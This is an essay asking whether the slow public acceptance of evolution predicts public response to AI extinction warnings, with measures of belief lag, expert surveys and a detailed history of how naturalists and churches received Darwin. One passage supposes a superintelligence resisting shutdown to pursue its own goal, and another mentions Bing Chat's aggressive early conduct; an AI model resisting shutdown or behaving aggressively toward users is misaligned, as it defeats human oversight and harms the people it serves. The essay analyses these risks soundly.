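# Does the Slow Public Acceptance of Evolution Predict How the Public Will Respond to Expert Warnings About AI?

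## The comparison and how a lag in belief is measured

Scientists often accept a claim long before the wider public does, and evolution is the best-known case. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most naturalists accepted evolution within about fifteen years, while many churches and much of the American public took a century or more. The public was also slower than scientists to accept that the Earth moves round the Sun. Physics Today's *Science controversies past and present* dates general acceptance to the late seventeenth century among scientists and the late eighteenth among the public.

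In the 2020s, a growing number of leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers warned that the technology could cause human extinction. The slow public acceptance of evolution suggests that the public will believe this warning well after experts do, and that powerful institutions will resist it in the meantime. Recent polls complicate this prediction, because the public reports at least as much worry about AI as researchers do. However, polls on evolution measure belief rather than worry.

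### Evolution and AI risk

The word "evolution" covers two claims that a person can accept separately. Common descent is the claim that living species, including humans, descend from shared ancestors. Natural selection is Darwin's explanation of how species changed. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three parts: organisms have more offspring than they need to replace themselves, the offspring differ from one another, and those that fit their surroundings survive to reproduce while others die first. When offspring inherit the differences, the useful ones become more common over the generations. Many people have accepted common descent while believing that God guided the process.

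AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale, not separate harms such as lost jobs, biased decisions and fraud. The usual fear concerns superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people. Such a system might resist being switched off if that would stop it from reaching a goal of its own. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, adds that somebody might build a dangerous system on purpose. In May 2023 many well-known figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of the danger within the field differ enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The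 ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, considers it effectively zero.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument from evolution runs as follows.

1. Experts accepted evolution early.
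2. The public followed decades later.
3. Institutional opposition (organised effort by churches, companies, parties or campaign groups to resist a scientific claim or its consequences) lengthened the delay. Accommodation, in which an institution accepts the claim on terms that leave its own central commitments standing, shortened it.
4. AI risk resembles evolution in the respects that produced the delay.
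5. Therefore public belief in AI risk will trail expert belief.

The conclusion could be false even if all the historical premises are true, because the inference from evolution to AI depends on the fourth premise. The conclusion is also vague about how long the delay would be. A delay of three or four years would be unsurprising, but one of several decades would be serious, since by Hinton's estimate the danger falls within thirty years.

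The comparison also assumes that the public gets its belief from the experts. That is roughly right for common descent, since few people could weigh the fossils and the anatomy for themselves. But people can come to fear AI through a chatbot or a film, before researchers agree. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay, suggests that frightening behaviour by released products could shift the public debate, and gives the aggressive early conduct of Microsoft's Bing Chat as an example.

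No published work appears to develop this argument in full. The nearest comparisons concern human uniqueness. Speaking in New York in May 2026, Hinton listed Copernicus, who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin, who classed people as animals, and predicted that AI would bring a third humiliation. Lichtenberg reports him saying that "people are reacting just like they did with Copernicus and with Darwin". In his account, they were resisting the idea that AI could match everything about them, which is different from the idea that AI could kill them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that researchers were making "interactive fiction", not beings. His objection applies more to the humiliation than to the danger because, as Yampolskiy points out, a system need not be conscious to do harm.

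Hinton is also a co-author of the paper by Cambria and colleagues, which discusses the comparison at the greatest length. They start from Sigmund Freud's list of wounds to human vanity (Copernicus, Darwin and Freud's own account of the unconscious) and add AI as a fourth. Similar ideas came earlier. Explaining the Future's *Fourth Discontinuity* describes a book by Bruce Mazlish that puts the convergence of people and machines after the same three names, and Hay Festival's *The Fourth Revolution* describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's version, in which life among networked devices comes fourth. Cambria and colleagues come closest to a claim about delay when they describe resistance to Darwin as denial, ridicule or selective acceptance, followed by gradual integration. They see a modern parallel in anxieties about AI.

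Two details of their paper weaken it as support for the argument above. They expect people to absorb the lesson of AI differently because people encounter AI every day, whereas understanding Copernicus and Darwin required study. They also class seeing AI as a rival "super-agent" as a defensive reaction, along with dismissing it as a mere tool. On that reading, people who fear an AI catastrophe are among those resisting the new idea, like the people who rejected evolution.

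Writers who discuss doubt about AI risk mostly compare it with doubt about climate change. Yampolskiy takes the wording of his definition of "AI risk denial" from an encyclopaedia article on climate change denial. He mentions evolution only once, remarking that people sceptical of it are likelier to be sceptical of AI risk, and cites one web article from 2011 as support. Field notes that scepticism about climate science delayed policy, and adds that undue alarm about AI would also do harm. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an online essay, likens the predictions of AI catastrophe, rather than the doubt about them, to religious belief, specifically Christian predictions of the end of the world. It also finds climate scientists more credible than AI researchers. If that is right, public doubt about AI risk is reasonable and there is no delay in belief to explain.

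### Lag and gap

Two measures keep the discussion honest. The lag is a length of time:

lag = date a majority of the public accepts the claim − date a majority of experts accepts it

The gap is a difference between two shares on a single date:

gap = share of experts who accept the claim − share of the public who accept it

Public acceptance here means the share of a population that agrees with a claim in a representative survey. A large positive gap between expert agreement and public acceptance is close to what Project Syndicate's *How to Change People's Minds About Science* calls a "consensus gap", an issue on which most scientists agree but much of the public remains unconvinced.

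If 90% of experts and 35% of the public accept a hypothetical claim in 1900, the gap is 55 percentage points. If a majority of experts first accepted it in 1880 and a majority of the public first accepts it in 1945, the lag is 65 years. If 40% of experts and 60% of the public accept a second hypothetical claim in 2025, the gap is minus 20 points because the public is ahead. The lag can't be calculated yet, since experts have not reached a majority and may never do so. If they reach one in 2030 and the public first reached one in 2022, the lag would be minus 8 years.

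A lag can end while a wide gap remains, as when public acceptance reaches 51% and expert acceptance is 97%, a gap of 46 points. For older cases, the lag is a rough estimate. The dates for Copernicus imply a lag of about a hundred years, but there were no opinion polls in the eighteenth century, so historians have to infer what ordinary people believed from what people printed, taught and preached at the time.

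Both measures depend on the measurer's choices, and the wording of the claim matters a great deal. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about a tenth of those he wrote to. He found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures total more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. People could draw on this survey to argue either that most experts are alarmed or that most are not. The same problem arises with evolution, because naturalists accepted common descent much sooner than natural selection.

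The choice of experts matters as much. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, safety researchers in Field's survey gave the "overstated" statement an average of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship programme, so the exact averages are not very reliable, but the difference is large. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because knowing how to build a system doesn't mean knowing how it might fail. He has a point, but people tend to enter safety research because they are already worried, so counting only safety researchers almost guarantees agreement. Similarly, a historian who counted only Darwin's allies would date the scientific acceptance of evolution too early.

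The measured lag also depends on the population and the threshold. The delay of a century or more describes much of the American public, and other countries may have followed a different course. In the first invented example, if experts reached a stricter threshold of 75% in 1890 and the public reached it in 1990, the lag is 100 years instead of 65. AI risk needs a second threshold, for how likely a person must think the harm is to count as believing the warning, because the warning is about a probability. Hinton, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, puts the chance of it within thirty years at 10% to 20%, which means he thinks it unlikely. A survey that asked whether AI *will* destroy humanity would count him as a doubter.

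### Belief, worry, priority and action

The public can respond to a warning in four ways, which polls often fail to distinguish. People can believe the claim, worry about it, rank the problem above others, or support action such as a law or a halt to development. Ranking includes salience, which is how much the problem matters to people without prompting when they name the country's troubles or decide how to vote.

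None of these guarantees the next. People may think a catastrophe possible without worrying about it, or worry about an event they think improbable, such as a house fire. The 2023 statement asked for a further judgement, that AI risk belongs among the world's priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement) collects the objections of survey respondents. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which seemed to them more dangerous or more realistic. One allowed that the risks were worth considering, "but not to that extreme". A tally of agreement with the statement would group that person with those who see no danger.

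Action may be the hardest response to obtain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thoughts of death and misjudge exponential growth. Accepting evolution rarely required such action. It had consequences for schools and sermons, but a person could accept common descent without changing their daily life. A fair comparison is therefore between belief about evolution and belief about AI. Worry, priority and support for action are further questions about AI.

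Explanations of disbelief also differ. The deficit model holds that people reject scientific claims mainly because they lack information. Yampolskiy applies it to his fellow researchers when he writes that education seems to be the only remedy. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) draws two rival explanations from research on climate opinion. One is based on perceived consensus, the share of experts a person believes agree. The other is based on motivated reasoning, in which people resist evidence that threatens their worldview or self-worth. Identity-protective reasoning, in which people protect their standing in a group, is closely related.

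### What the comparison needs

Evolution can be a guide only if AI experts hold a settled view for the public to lag behind, and if there is some way to show that they do. Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no mechanism for forming consensus on AI policy and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take up the task.

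The public must also start out unpersuaded, because there is no lag to measure if people already accept a claim when experts begin to agree on it.

The comparison also requires an institution with a stake in denial, because the historical premises depend largely on opposition. For evolution, the obvious candidates are churches, which had doctrine and authority to protect. For AI, Yampolskiy points to companies and researchers whose income depends on unobstructed development, and likens them to the tobacco and oil industries. A financial stake may affect denial differently from a doctrinal one, because a firm can change its position when the market or the law changes, without having to reinterpret scripture.

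Finally, opinion needs enough time to change. The delay in accepting evolution was long enough for several generations to grow up and die. If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, there won't be time for so slow a change. Yampolskiy contrasts climate change, which warms the planet by a few degrees in a century, with the sudden arrival of superintelligence, which he says would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

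Whether or not these conditions hold, the two cases differ because common descent is a claim about the past and AI risk is a probability about the future. Public opinion could not affect whether common descent was true. If humanity survives another thirty years, that will not show that an estimate of 15% was wrong. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an online essay, argues that there is less reason to defer to experts on forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and rest on several assumptions. Its example is a physician, who reads a scan better than a child does but may be no better at predicting an apocalypse. That goes too far, because researchers can test how present systems behave and revise their estimates, but it does identify a reason for doubt that a Victorian reader of Darwin did not have. The newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* observes that Copernicus and Darwin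 discovered facts about nature that were already true, whereas people are building AI and can choose how. If the public believed the warning early and acted on it, catastrophe might become less likely, and later pollsters could then mistake the public's caution for error.

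## How scientists came to accept evolution after 1859

Before 1859, most British and American naturalists believed that species did not change. *Progress of Biology in England* (Lubbock, 1881) recalls that fifty years earlier the general opinion was that "animals and plants came into existence just as we now see them". *The Argument for Organic Evolution Before The Origin of Species I* (Lovejoy, 1909) reports that few English naturalists of high standing accepted common descent before Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, and almost none said so in public. Opinion then changed quickly. *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century* (Larson, 2009) concludes that virtually every laboratory biologist and field naturalist accepted evolution by 1880.

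Natural selection lost ground for the rest of the nineteenth century, and by 1900 biologists were writing of its eclipse. It recovered fully only in the 1930s and 1940s, when biologists combined it with genetics. Scientists therefore accepted natural selection some sixty or seventy years after they accepted evolution itself.

The familiar story of a single Darwinian Revolution leaves out this interval. The idea of such a revolution goes back to Darwin's own day, but Hesketh (2022) finds that it became entrenched only around the centenary of the *Origin* in 1959. By then scientists had accepted natural selection, and it was easy to assume they had done so from the start.

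### The evidence for common descent

Darwin argued from facts that made little sense under the rival view, special creation, which held that God made each species separately. The hands, paddles and wings of different mammals share one five-fingered bone structure, although they are used for grasping, swimming and flying. People also have a tailbone but no tail. Inheritance from a shared ancestor explains both facts.

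The distribution of species also supported evolution. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, observed that Bali and Lombok lie less than fifteen miles apart, yet their birds and mammals differ more than those of England and Japan. One would expect such a boundary if animals spread from the place where they evolved and changed as they went, with deep water stopping most of them. The same reasoning explained why remote oceanic islands had no native land mammals. Joseph Dalton Hooker at Kew Gardens in London and Asa Gray at Harvard applied it to plants.

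Fossils supplied the most dramatic evidence. In 1861 quarry workers in Bavaria found *Archaeopteryx*, a feathered animal with reptilian features. The specimen had no head, and the zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley speculated that the living animal had teeth. In 1872 the American palaeontologist O. C. Marsh identified two toothed birds from Kansas, and five years later a second *Archaeopteryx* turned up with a head and teeth. Marsh also assembled a series of fossil horses, from early forms with four or five toes to the modern single hoof. Huxley called the series "demonstrative evidence of evolution" when he visited America in 1876.

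Most of these discoveries came too late to explain the first conversions. Huxley was already congratulating Darwin on the triumph of his ideas in 1868, before Marsh had described his toothed birds. The early converts relied mainly on anatomy and geography, and on the conviction that science should look for natural causes. Gray complained that special creation "neither explains nor pretends to explain" anything in biology. His collaborator George Frederick Wright, a minister and geologist, held that scientists must exhaust the known causes before turning to a supernatural one. A naturalist could accept this rule and still believe, as Gray did, that God worked through evolution.

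### Supporters and opponents

Hooker, Darwin's closest scientific friend, accepted evolution early. In a letter that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, he thanked Darwin for "your glorious book" and reported that the geologist Charles Lyell was "absolutely gloating over it". Lyell was not yet convinced, even though Darwin had built on his account of slow geological change. He admitted to Huxley that his feelings held him back more than his judgement did, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *How Darwin Upended the World*. He fully accepted evolution only in the tenth edition of his *Principles of Geology*, near the end of the 1860s.

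Gray arranged the first American edition of the *Origin*, and his reputation as an orthodox Christian made the book more respectable. Huxley was its most combative defender in Britain. Yet *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that both men concluded Darwin had not proved that natural selection was the effective cause of evolution.

Darwin was willing to settle for scientists accepting evolution without natural selection. He told Gray in 1863 that he cared much about natural selection, but that it seemed "utterly unimportant compared to the question of Creation or Modification". For about ten years he assured his scientific acquaintances that he would not press them on the cause if they would admit that species change. This made evolution much easier for them to accept. As late as 1880 Huxley apologised to him for slighting natural selection in a lecture, explaining that the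 first task was still to "drive the fact of evolution into people's heads".

The Darwinians also organised through a small circle called the X Club. Through it, Huxley and his friends secured leading posts in scientific societies, placed supporters in universities and museums, and influenced the editorial policy of journals. Larson writes that they deliberately tried to minimise open scientific debate. By the 1880s the remaining British opponents were complaining that Darwinism had become a dogma shielded from challenge. Their complaint had some merit, because a group with influence over appointments can make agreement look wider than it is. But the X Club did not control American science, and naturalists there came to accept evolution over much the same years.

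Several of the most eminent critics objected more to natural selection than to descent. Richard Owen, Britain's leading comparative anatomist, said that natural selection rested on "a purely conjectural basis". The astronomer John Herschel dismissed it as "the law of higgledy-piggledy". But Herschel could imagine species changing step by step if an intelligence guided the steps, and Owen later proposed that species change through inborn tendencies. Louis Agassiz, a Swiss-born zoologist and Gray's colleague at Harvard, went further and rejected evolution in every form until he died in 1873.

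### The Copley Medal

Five years after the *Origin*, the Royal Society of London gave Darwin its highest honour, the Copley Medal, but not for that book. *Darwin and the Copley Medal* (Burkhardt, 2001) describes how this happened. Darwin's friends first nominated him in 1862, but the society's council chose a chemist. In 1863 Owen nominated Adam Sedgwick, the geologist who had taught Darwin and now called the *Origin* a "baseless theory", and Sedgwick won. Edward Sabine, the society's president, admitted privately that he had interfered in the vote more than he would like to do again. He feared that people would see a medal for Darwin as an endorsement of the book.

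Darwin's supporters tried to work around this fear. Their formal nominations listed his geology, zoology and botany and left out the *Origin*, but they argued in the council that the book strengthened his case. In 1863 the physiologist William Carpenter read a passage in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the theory an "unimpeachable example of a legitimate hypothesis". Darwin won the Copley Medal in 1864 with twelve of twenty votes.

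Sabine then spoiled the victory in his public address on 30 November. He remarked that some members might accept the theory while others might reject it or wait for better evidence, and he said of the *Origin* itself, "we have expressly omitted it from the grounds of our award". Huxley stood up and asked for the minutes of the council meeting, which contained no decision about the book. On 5 December 1864 Stokes, one of the society's secretaries, wrote to Huxley defending the phrase as a simple statement of fact. Huxley replied that it still implied a formal decision by the whole council. The society softened the printed version to "we have not included it in our award".

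The vote to give Darwin the medal is weak evidence of what naturalists believed. Only three of the council's twenty-one members were natural scientists, and two of Darwin's votes came from physicians in their seventies who knew nothing about him. Hugh Falconer, who seconded the nomination, admired Darwin but had not accepted his theory. The medal does show that in 1864 the leaders of British science could honour Darwin as a naturalist without committing themselves on the origin of species. At the dinner afterwards, Lyell predicted that the public would connect the medal with the *Origin* anyway.

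### How many accepted evolution, and when

Sabine suspected that his age was partly why he resisted the new opinions, which he wrote had taken hold of "the younger Geologists and Zoologists". The physicist Max Planck later proposed a similar general rule, that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck was right, even among scientists, opinion changes through cohort replacement, the arrival of younger people with different views.

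David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the rule on evolution in "Planck's Principle", published in the journal *Science* in 1978. They used the written opinions of British scientists (78 of them, according to Hektoen International) to establish whether and when each one accepted the evolution of species between 1859 and 1869. Only a small minority still held out after 1869, and they were almost ten years older, on average, than the scientists who had accepted evolution by then. Among those who had accepted it, however, age in 1859 was unrelated to how soon they did so.

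Age therefore had a small effect, and Hektoen International is slightly wrong to report that it had none. More importantly, most of these scientists changed their minds in mid-career, since ten years is too short for one generation to replace another. The method counts only people who put an opinion in writing, so it misses naturalists who were undecided and kept quiet.

The best count for the United States is in the historian Ronald Numbers's *Darwinism Comes to America* (1998). According to the Danny Reviews review of the book, his sample was the eighty naturalists who joined the National Academy of Sciences between 1863 and 1900. Larson reports that Numbers concluded nearly all of them had accepted evolution or died by the mid-1870s. Numbers found no sudden revolution after the *Origin*, and few of these naturalists regarded natural selection as the main mechanism of evolution.

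The words "or died" mean Planck's rule could still be partly right. The sample is also biased towards acceptance, because members who joined near 1900 had probably trained after the argument was over. But a different count by Numbers, in an article on creationism, gives a similar picture. He writes that about twenty years after the *Origin*, special creationists could name only two working naturalists in North America who had not accepted some theory of evolution: John William Dawson of Montreal and Arnold Guyot of Princeton.

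On this evidence, a majority of British scientists accepted evolution during the 1860s, and American naturalists had followed by the mid-1870s. Acceptance was slower in France, where the authority of the anatomist Georges Cuvier, who had ridiculed an earlier theory of evolution, held the idea back for a generation after his death. Evolution had little effect on nineteenth-century science in southern Europe or Latin America.

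The dates when scientists accepted evolution are also less certain for humans than for other species. Darwin left human origins almost entirely out of the *Origin* and did not publish *The Descent of Man* until 1871. Larson finds that any direct evolutionary link between human and animal nature remained highly controversial throughout the century. Many naturalists who accepted that horses had evolved would not say the same of the human mind. Pollsters later asked the public specifically about humans, so comparing those answers with the views of naturalists in the 1870s means judging the public on a harder question.

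### What general readers made of it

Victorian Britain had no opinion polls, so historians have to judge the public's views by what people read. In *Darwin and the General Reader* (1958), Alvar Ellegård examined more than a hundred British newspapers and periodicals published between 1859 and 1872. He recorded how much space each one gave to Darwinian topics and what position it took on questions such as natural selection and the natural origin of humankind, and he summarised the results on a numerical scale (Cantor, 2001, *Quaker responses to Darwin*).

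Literary and scientific periodicals reacted to the *Origin* at once, while the popular press largely ignored it. General publications discussed it only when its implications for theology and human nature became clear, and each social group then responded according to its political and religious prejudices. Ellegård argues that the public generally accepted evolution but ignored or rejected natural selection.

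If Ellegård is right, much of the British reading public was only a few years behind the naturalists, and it accepted and doubted the same parts of the theory. That lag would be far shorter than the American one. But the press is an uncertain guide to public belief. Readers of newspapers and reviews were better educated than the population as a whole, so these publications probably make acceptance look more common than it was. They may not even represent their own readers' views. For example, Ellegård drew his conclusions about the Quakers from two periodicals, but British Quakers had no consensus on evolution and no procedure for reaching one.

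### The objections to natural selection

In December 1864 Darwin wrote to Sabine that he felt "no shadow of doubt on the future progress of Natural Selection". But the theory was about to lose support, and two objections to it were so serious that he never fully answered them.

One objection to Darwin's theory was that the Earth might be too young for it. Darwin had assumed that natural selection had almost limitless time. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Earth was about 100 million years old. He assumed that the planet began molten and calculated how long it would take to cool to its present temperatures.

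A young Earth was less of a problem for evolution in general than for natural selection. Every theory of evolution requires a long time, but according to Scientific American, natural selection requires much more than a guided process does. Selection depends on useful variations turning up, whereas a guided process moves directly toward its goal. Biologists who accepted Kelvin's figure therefore kept evolution but looked for a faster mechanism. Many turned to Lamarckism, the theory that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life, and Darwin added more of it to later editions of the *Origin*.

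In the early twentieth century, physicists realised that radioactive elements inside the Earth generate heat as they decay, so the planet cools far more slowly than Kelvin had supposed. Scientists could also use radioactivity to date rocks. The modern estimate of the Earth's age is about 4.5 billion years, some forty-five times Kelvin's figure.

The other objection concerned inheritance. Most naturalists, including Darwin, assumed that offspring blend their parents' characteristics. Fleeming Jenkin, a Scottish engineer, argued in an 1867 review that blending would destroy any rare improvement. Suppose one bird in a large population has a beak 8 millimetres longer than normal and mates with an ordinary bird, as do its descendants. Its young have beaks 4 millimetres longer than normal, the next generation 2 and the one after 1. After *n* generations the extra length is (1/2)ⁿ of the original,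 or less than a thousandth after ten. Even if the long-beaked bird leaves more young than its neighbours, the difference soon becomes too small for selection to have much effect.

Darwin replied that selection did not depend on rare individuals. In an example quoted in Norton's *The Biometric Defense of Darwinism*, he conceded that a single bird with a strongly curved beak would have little chance of establishing its kind. But if many birds had more or less curved beaks, and those with the straightest beaks died in greater numbers each generation, the whole population would shift toward curved beaks.

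This deals only with the lone bird, not the whole problem. If every offspring is the exact average of two parents who paired at random, the population's variance (a measure of how much its members differ) halves in each generation. New differences would have to keep arising at an enormous rate to replace those lost. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that carry its characteristics to the offspring. Some could lie dormant and reappear later undiluted. Few scientists accepted the theory.

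Gregor Mendel had already published the solution in 1866, but his work was largely overlooked until 1900. His experiments on peas indicated that parents pass on discrete units, now called genes. A parent with one copy of a new variant has a one-half chance of passing it to each offspring. Because genes do not blend, any offspring that inherits the variant receives it whole, so a useful variant can spread through a population instead of fading away.

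### From eclipse to synthesis

For decades these difficulties left room for other theories. Larson writes that by 1900 four of them attracted the most attention alongside natural selection. Theistic evolutionists held that God directed evolution, and Lamarckians explained it by the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Supporters of orthogenesis believed that a trend, once established, continued under its own momentum even when it did harm, and some blamed a trend toward enormous antlers for the extinction of the Irish elk. Advocates of saltation thought that new species appeared in sudden jumps.

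Bowler argues in *Revisiting the Eclipse of Darwinism* that Darwin's book was a catalyst, but that his theory was too radical for his contemporaries to accept as he meant it. Most of them preferred to see evolution as purposeful progress. On his account, even the rapid conversion of the 1860s was partly to a view Darwin had not proposed. Early in the twentieth century, the German scientist Eberhard Dennert declared that he and his colleagues were "standing by the deathbed of Darwinism", by which he meant natural selection. By the 1920s most biologists accepted evolution but were still arguing about how it happened, according to *Introducing “The Trial of the Century”*.

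Agreement on the cause of evolution required mathematics that Darwin and Wallace did not have. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce saw at once that natural selection was essentially a statistical theory about populations, and The New York Review of Books' *Charles Darwin* estimates that most Darwinians took about fifty years to see this. From about 1918 to the early 1930s, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out how selection changes the frequency of Mendel's genes. They showed that even a slight advantage could transform a population, given enough generations. Naturalists and palaeontologists then connected this work with their own, and biologists call the result the modern synthesis.

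Even that agreement formed gradually. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that many early works of the synthesis allowed for several mechanisms of evolution, and that the insistence on natural selection "hardened" only in the 1940s. *The Unfinished Synthesis?* reports that other scholars have criticised his account.

Biologists could agree on common descent for so long without agreeing on its cause because the evidence for one did not depend on the other. The bones in a bat's wing, the birds of Lombok and the toes of fossil horses indicate shared ancestry whatever produced the changes. Marsh, who found those horses, believed that an internal force had driven the growth of brains over time, yet he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1877 that "to doubt evolution today is to doubt science". Disagreement about a mechanism, such as AI researchers' disagreement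 about how a catastrophe would happen, is therefore compatible with an expert consensus on the claim itself. But a claim and its mechanism are harder to separate in a forecast, because a future catastrophe has left no physical evidence and the case for expecting one depends much more on explaining how it would happen.

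## How churches came to terms with evolution

Churches responded to Darwin in different ways. Leading Church of England clergy accepted evolution within about twenty-five years of the *Origin*, perhaps a decade behind most naturalists, while the Catholic Church made no general statement until 1950. Presbyterians who shared a creed tolerated evolution in one city and removed a professor over it in another. Seventh-day Adventists still reject it. The churches that accepted evolution usually conceded that the human body might descend from animals but kept the doctrine that God creates the soul. In American surveys, their members are more likely to accept evolution, but official statements seem to explain only part of the difference.

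### The Church of England

The most famous religious response to Darwin came in Oxford on 30 June 1860, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In the traditional story, Samuel Wilberforce, the bishop of Oxford, mocked the *Origin* and asked Huxley whether he was descended from an ape on his grandfather's or his grandmother's side. Huxley replied that he would rather have an ape for an ancestor than a man who used his gifts to obscure the truth. The story ends with the audience siding with Huxley and science freeing itself from the Church's authority.

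Historians have doubted this story since at least the 1980s. Smith, in *The Huxley-Wilberforce ‘Debate’ on Evolution, 30 June 1860*, says most of it is slanted and some of it is untrue. Huxley and Wilberforce clashed during a general discussion, not a formal debate, and newspapers covered it so little that the public barely noticed. Lucas, in *Wilberforce and Huxley*, argues that the legend leaves out a good deal and adds much that the evidence doesn't support. Wilberforce had already written a long review of Darwin's book, arguing mostly on scientific grounds, and Darwin called the review "uncommonly clever". Hooker, who also spoke that day, thought his own reply had been more effective than Huxley's.

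Religion was still part of the quarrel. Historians had relied on an account in the *Athenaeum*, a weekly magazine that had cut objectionable material from it. England (2017), in *Censoring Huxley and Wilberforce*, found a fuller report in a local newspaper, the *Oxford Chronicle*. It contains more about religious objections to human evolution and about who should have authority in public discussions of science.

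Wilberforce did not speak for his whole Church. The next day Frederick Temple, then headmaster of Rugby School, preached in Oxford during the same scientific meeting and urged Christians to look for God in the laws of nature rather than in what science had not yet explained. In 1884, as bishop of Exeter, he argued in the Bampton Lectures, an Oxford series on Christian doctrine, that evolution strengthened the case for a designer. In his view, God had not made living things one by one but had "made them make themselves" by giving matter the power to develop. Temple allowed that the human body might have developed from lower animals, because Genesis was not a scientific account, but he did not think evolution could account for the spiritual faculty, which he attributed to God. These views did not prevent him from becoming archbishop of Canterbury in 1896.

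*Lux Mundi* (1889), a collection of essays by Oxford clergy edited by Charles Gore, went further. One contributor, Aubrey Moore, thought special creation was a less Christian theory than evolution. He reasoned that if God intervenes now and then to make a species, God must ordinarily be absent from nature. A God who is present in every natural process needs no such interventions, and evolution is how he works. Moore concluded that Darwinism had helped Christianity, though it had seemed to be an enemy. The book caused an uproar, but mainly because Gore's own essay admitted historical errors in the Old Testament.

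Bishops and Oxford theologians made it respectable in the Church of England to accept evolution. No church council or court ruled on the question, and a country vicar who disagreed could go on preaching as before.

### Presbyterians

Presbyterians had a detailed creed, the Westminster Confession, and church courts that could try a minister for departing from it. Charles Hodge of Princeton Theological Seminary in New Jersey gave the most famous Presbyterian judgment on Darwinism in his 1874 book *What Is Darwinism?*: "It is Atheism." The historical geographer David Livingstone complains in *The Idea of Design* (2009), a study of Princeton, that people have repeated this conclusion more often than they have explained it.

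Hodge separated Darwin's theory into evolution, natural selection and the denial that any purpose guided either. He observed that other people had proposed the first two, so the denial of purpose made Darwinism distinctive. He argued that denying design in nature was in effect denying God, though he did not call Darwin himself an atheist. By Hodge's definition, Asa Gray was not a Darwinian, because Gray believed that God guided evolution. Hodge's argument ruled out only unguided evolution, although he didn't accept guided evolution either.

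James McCosh, president of the neighbouring College of New Jersey (later Princeton University), told his students that evolution could be God's method. *Purpose Matters!*, a blog essay by RJS on Livingstone's work, reports Livingstone's view that the two men differed more in rhetoric than in substance, and neither would compromise on design.

B. B. Warfield, who joined the seminary in 1887, was a leading defender of inerrancy, the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors. Still, in lectures from 1888 he said that he saw nothing in scripture that had to conflict with evolution, except perhaps the account of God making Eve from Adam's rib. He insisted that God must govern the whole process and be free to add something new, above all the soul. Historians disagree about whether Warfield believed in evolution or merely permitted it, but either way, his belief in an inerrant Bible did not require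 him to reject it. Livingstone has also pointed to local influences on Princeton. The University of Aberdeen's summary of a lecture he gave there in 2014 lists McCosh himself, the non-Darwinian theories of evolution then current at the college, and awareness at the seminary that Darwin's writings were useful for breeding cattle (Warfield's father was a cattle breeder).

James Woodrow held much the same view as Warfield and lost his post for it. He taught at Columbia Theological Seminary in South Carolina, where he held a chair created to show the harmony of science and scripture. In May 1884 he told the alumni that Adam's body had probably descended from animals, while God had created his soul directly. He made an exception for Eve. Regional church assemblies protested, and the seminary's directors dismissed him that December, then reinstated him a year later. In 1886 his local church court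 acquitted him of heresy. The General Assembly of the southern Presbyterian church nevertheless declared that God had formed Adam's body from dust, without animal parents, and the directors removed Woodrow for good. He remained a minister in good standing. The southern church reversed itself only in 1969, when it stated that neither scripture nor its creeds excluded evolution as a scientific theory.

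### One creed in several cities

Livingstone's book *Dealing with Darwin* (2014) compares Presbyterian communities in Edinburgh, Belfast, Toronto, Princeton and Columbia. He explains in The Page 99 Test's *David N. Livingstone's Dealing with Darwin* (2014) that all five had the same theological heritage and confessional standards. If doctrine had determined how they responded to Darwin, they would have agreed.

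Events in 1874 led Presbyterians in Belfast and Edinburgh to respond differently to evolution. That August the physicist John Tyndall, as president of the British Association, told its meeting in Belfast that science would take the whole study of the universe's origins away from theology. Local Presbyterians thought he was using evolution to attack Christianity. They organised a winter of lectures in reply, and Robert Watts, who taught theology at their college, remained hostile to evolution for the rest of his life. In Edinburgh the same year, Robert Rainy, the new principal of New College, said in his inaugural address that theologians had little to fear from evolution. Evolution was a minor worry for his church compared with the fight it would soon have over William Robertson Smith, who applied historical criticism to the Old Testament and lost his professorship in 1881. Princeton had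 no one like Tyndall or Robertson Smith to contend with. In Toronto most scientists more or less ignored Darwin, while the theologians at Knox College adopted his ideas.

In an interview with the Christian History Institute, Livingstone traces the opposition to evolution at Columbia to slavery. Southern Presbyterians had defended slavery with a detailed literal reading of both Testaments, he says, and accepting Darwin required reading some passages more metaphorically. Slavery had been illegal for nearly two decades when Woodrow gave his address, but his opponents may still have been protecting the way of reading the Bible that their church had built around it.

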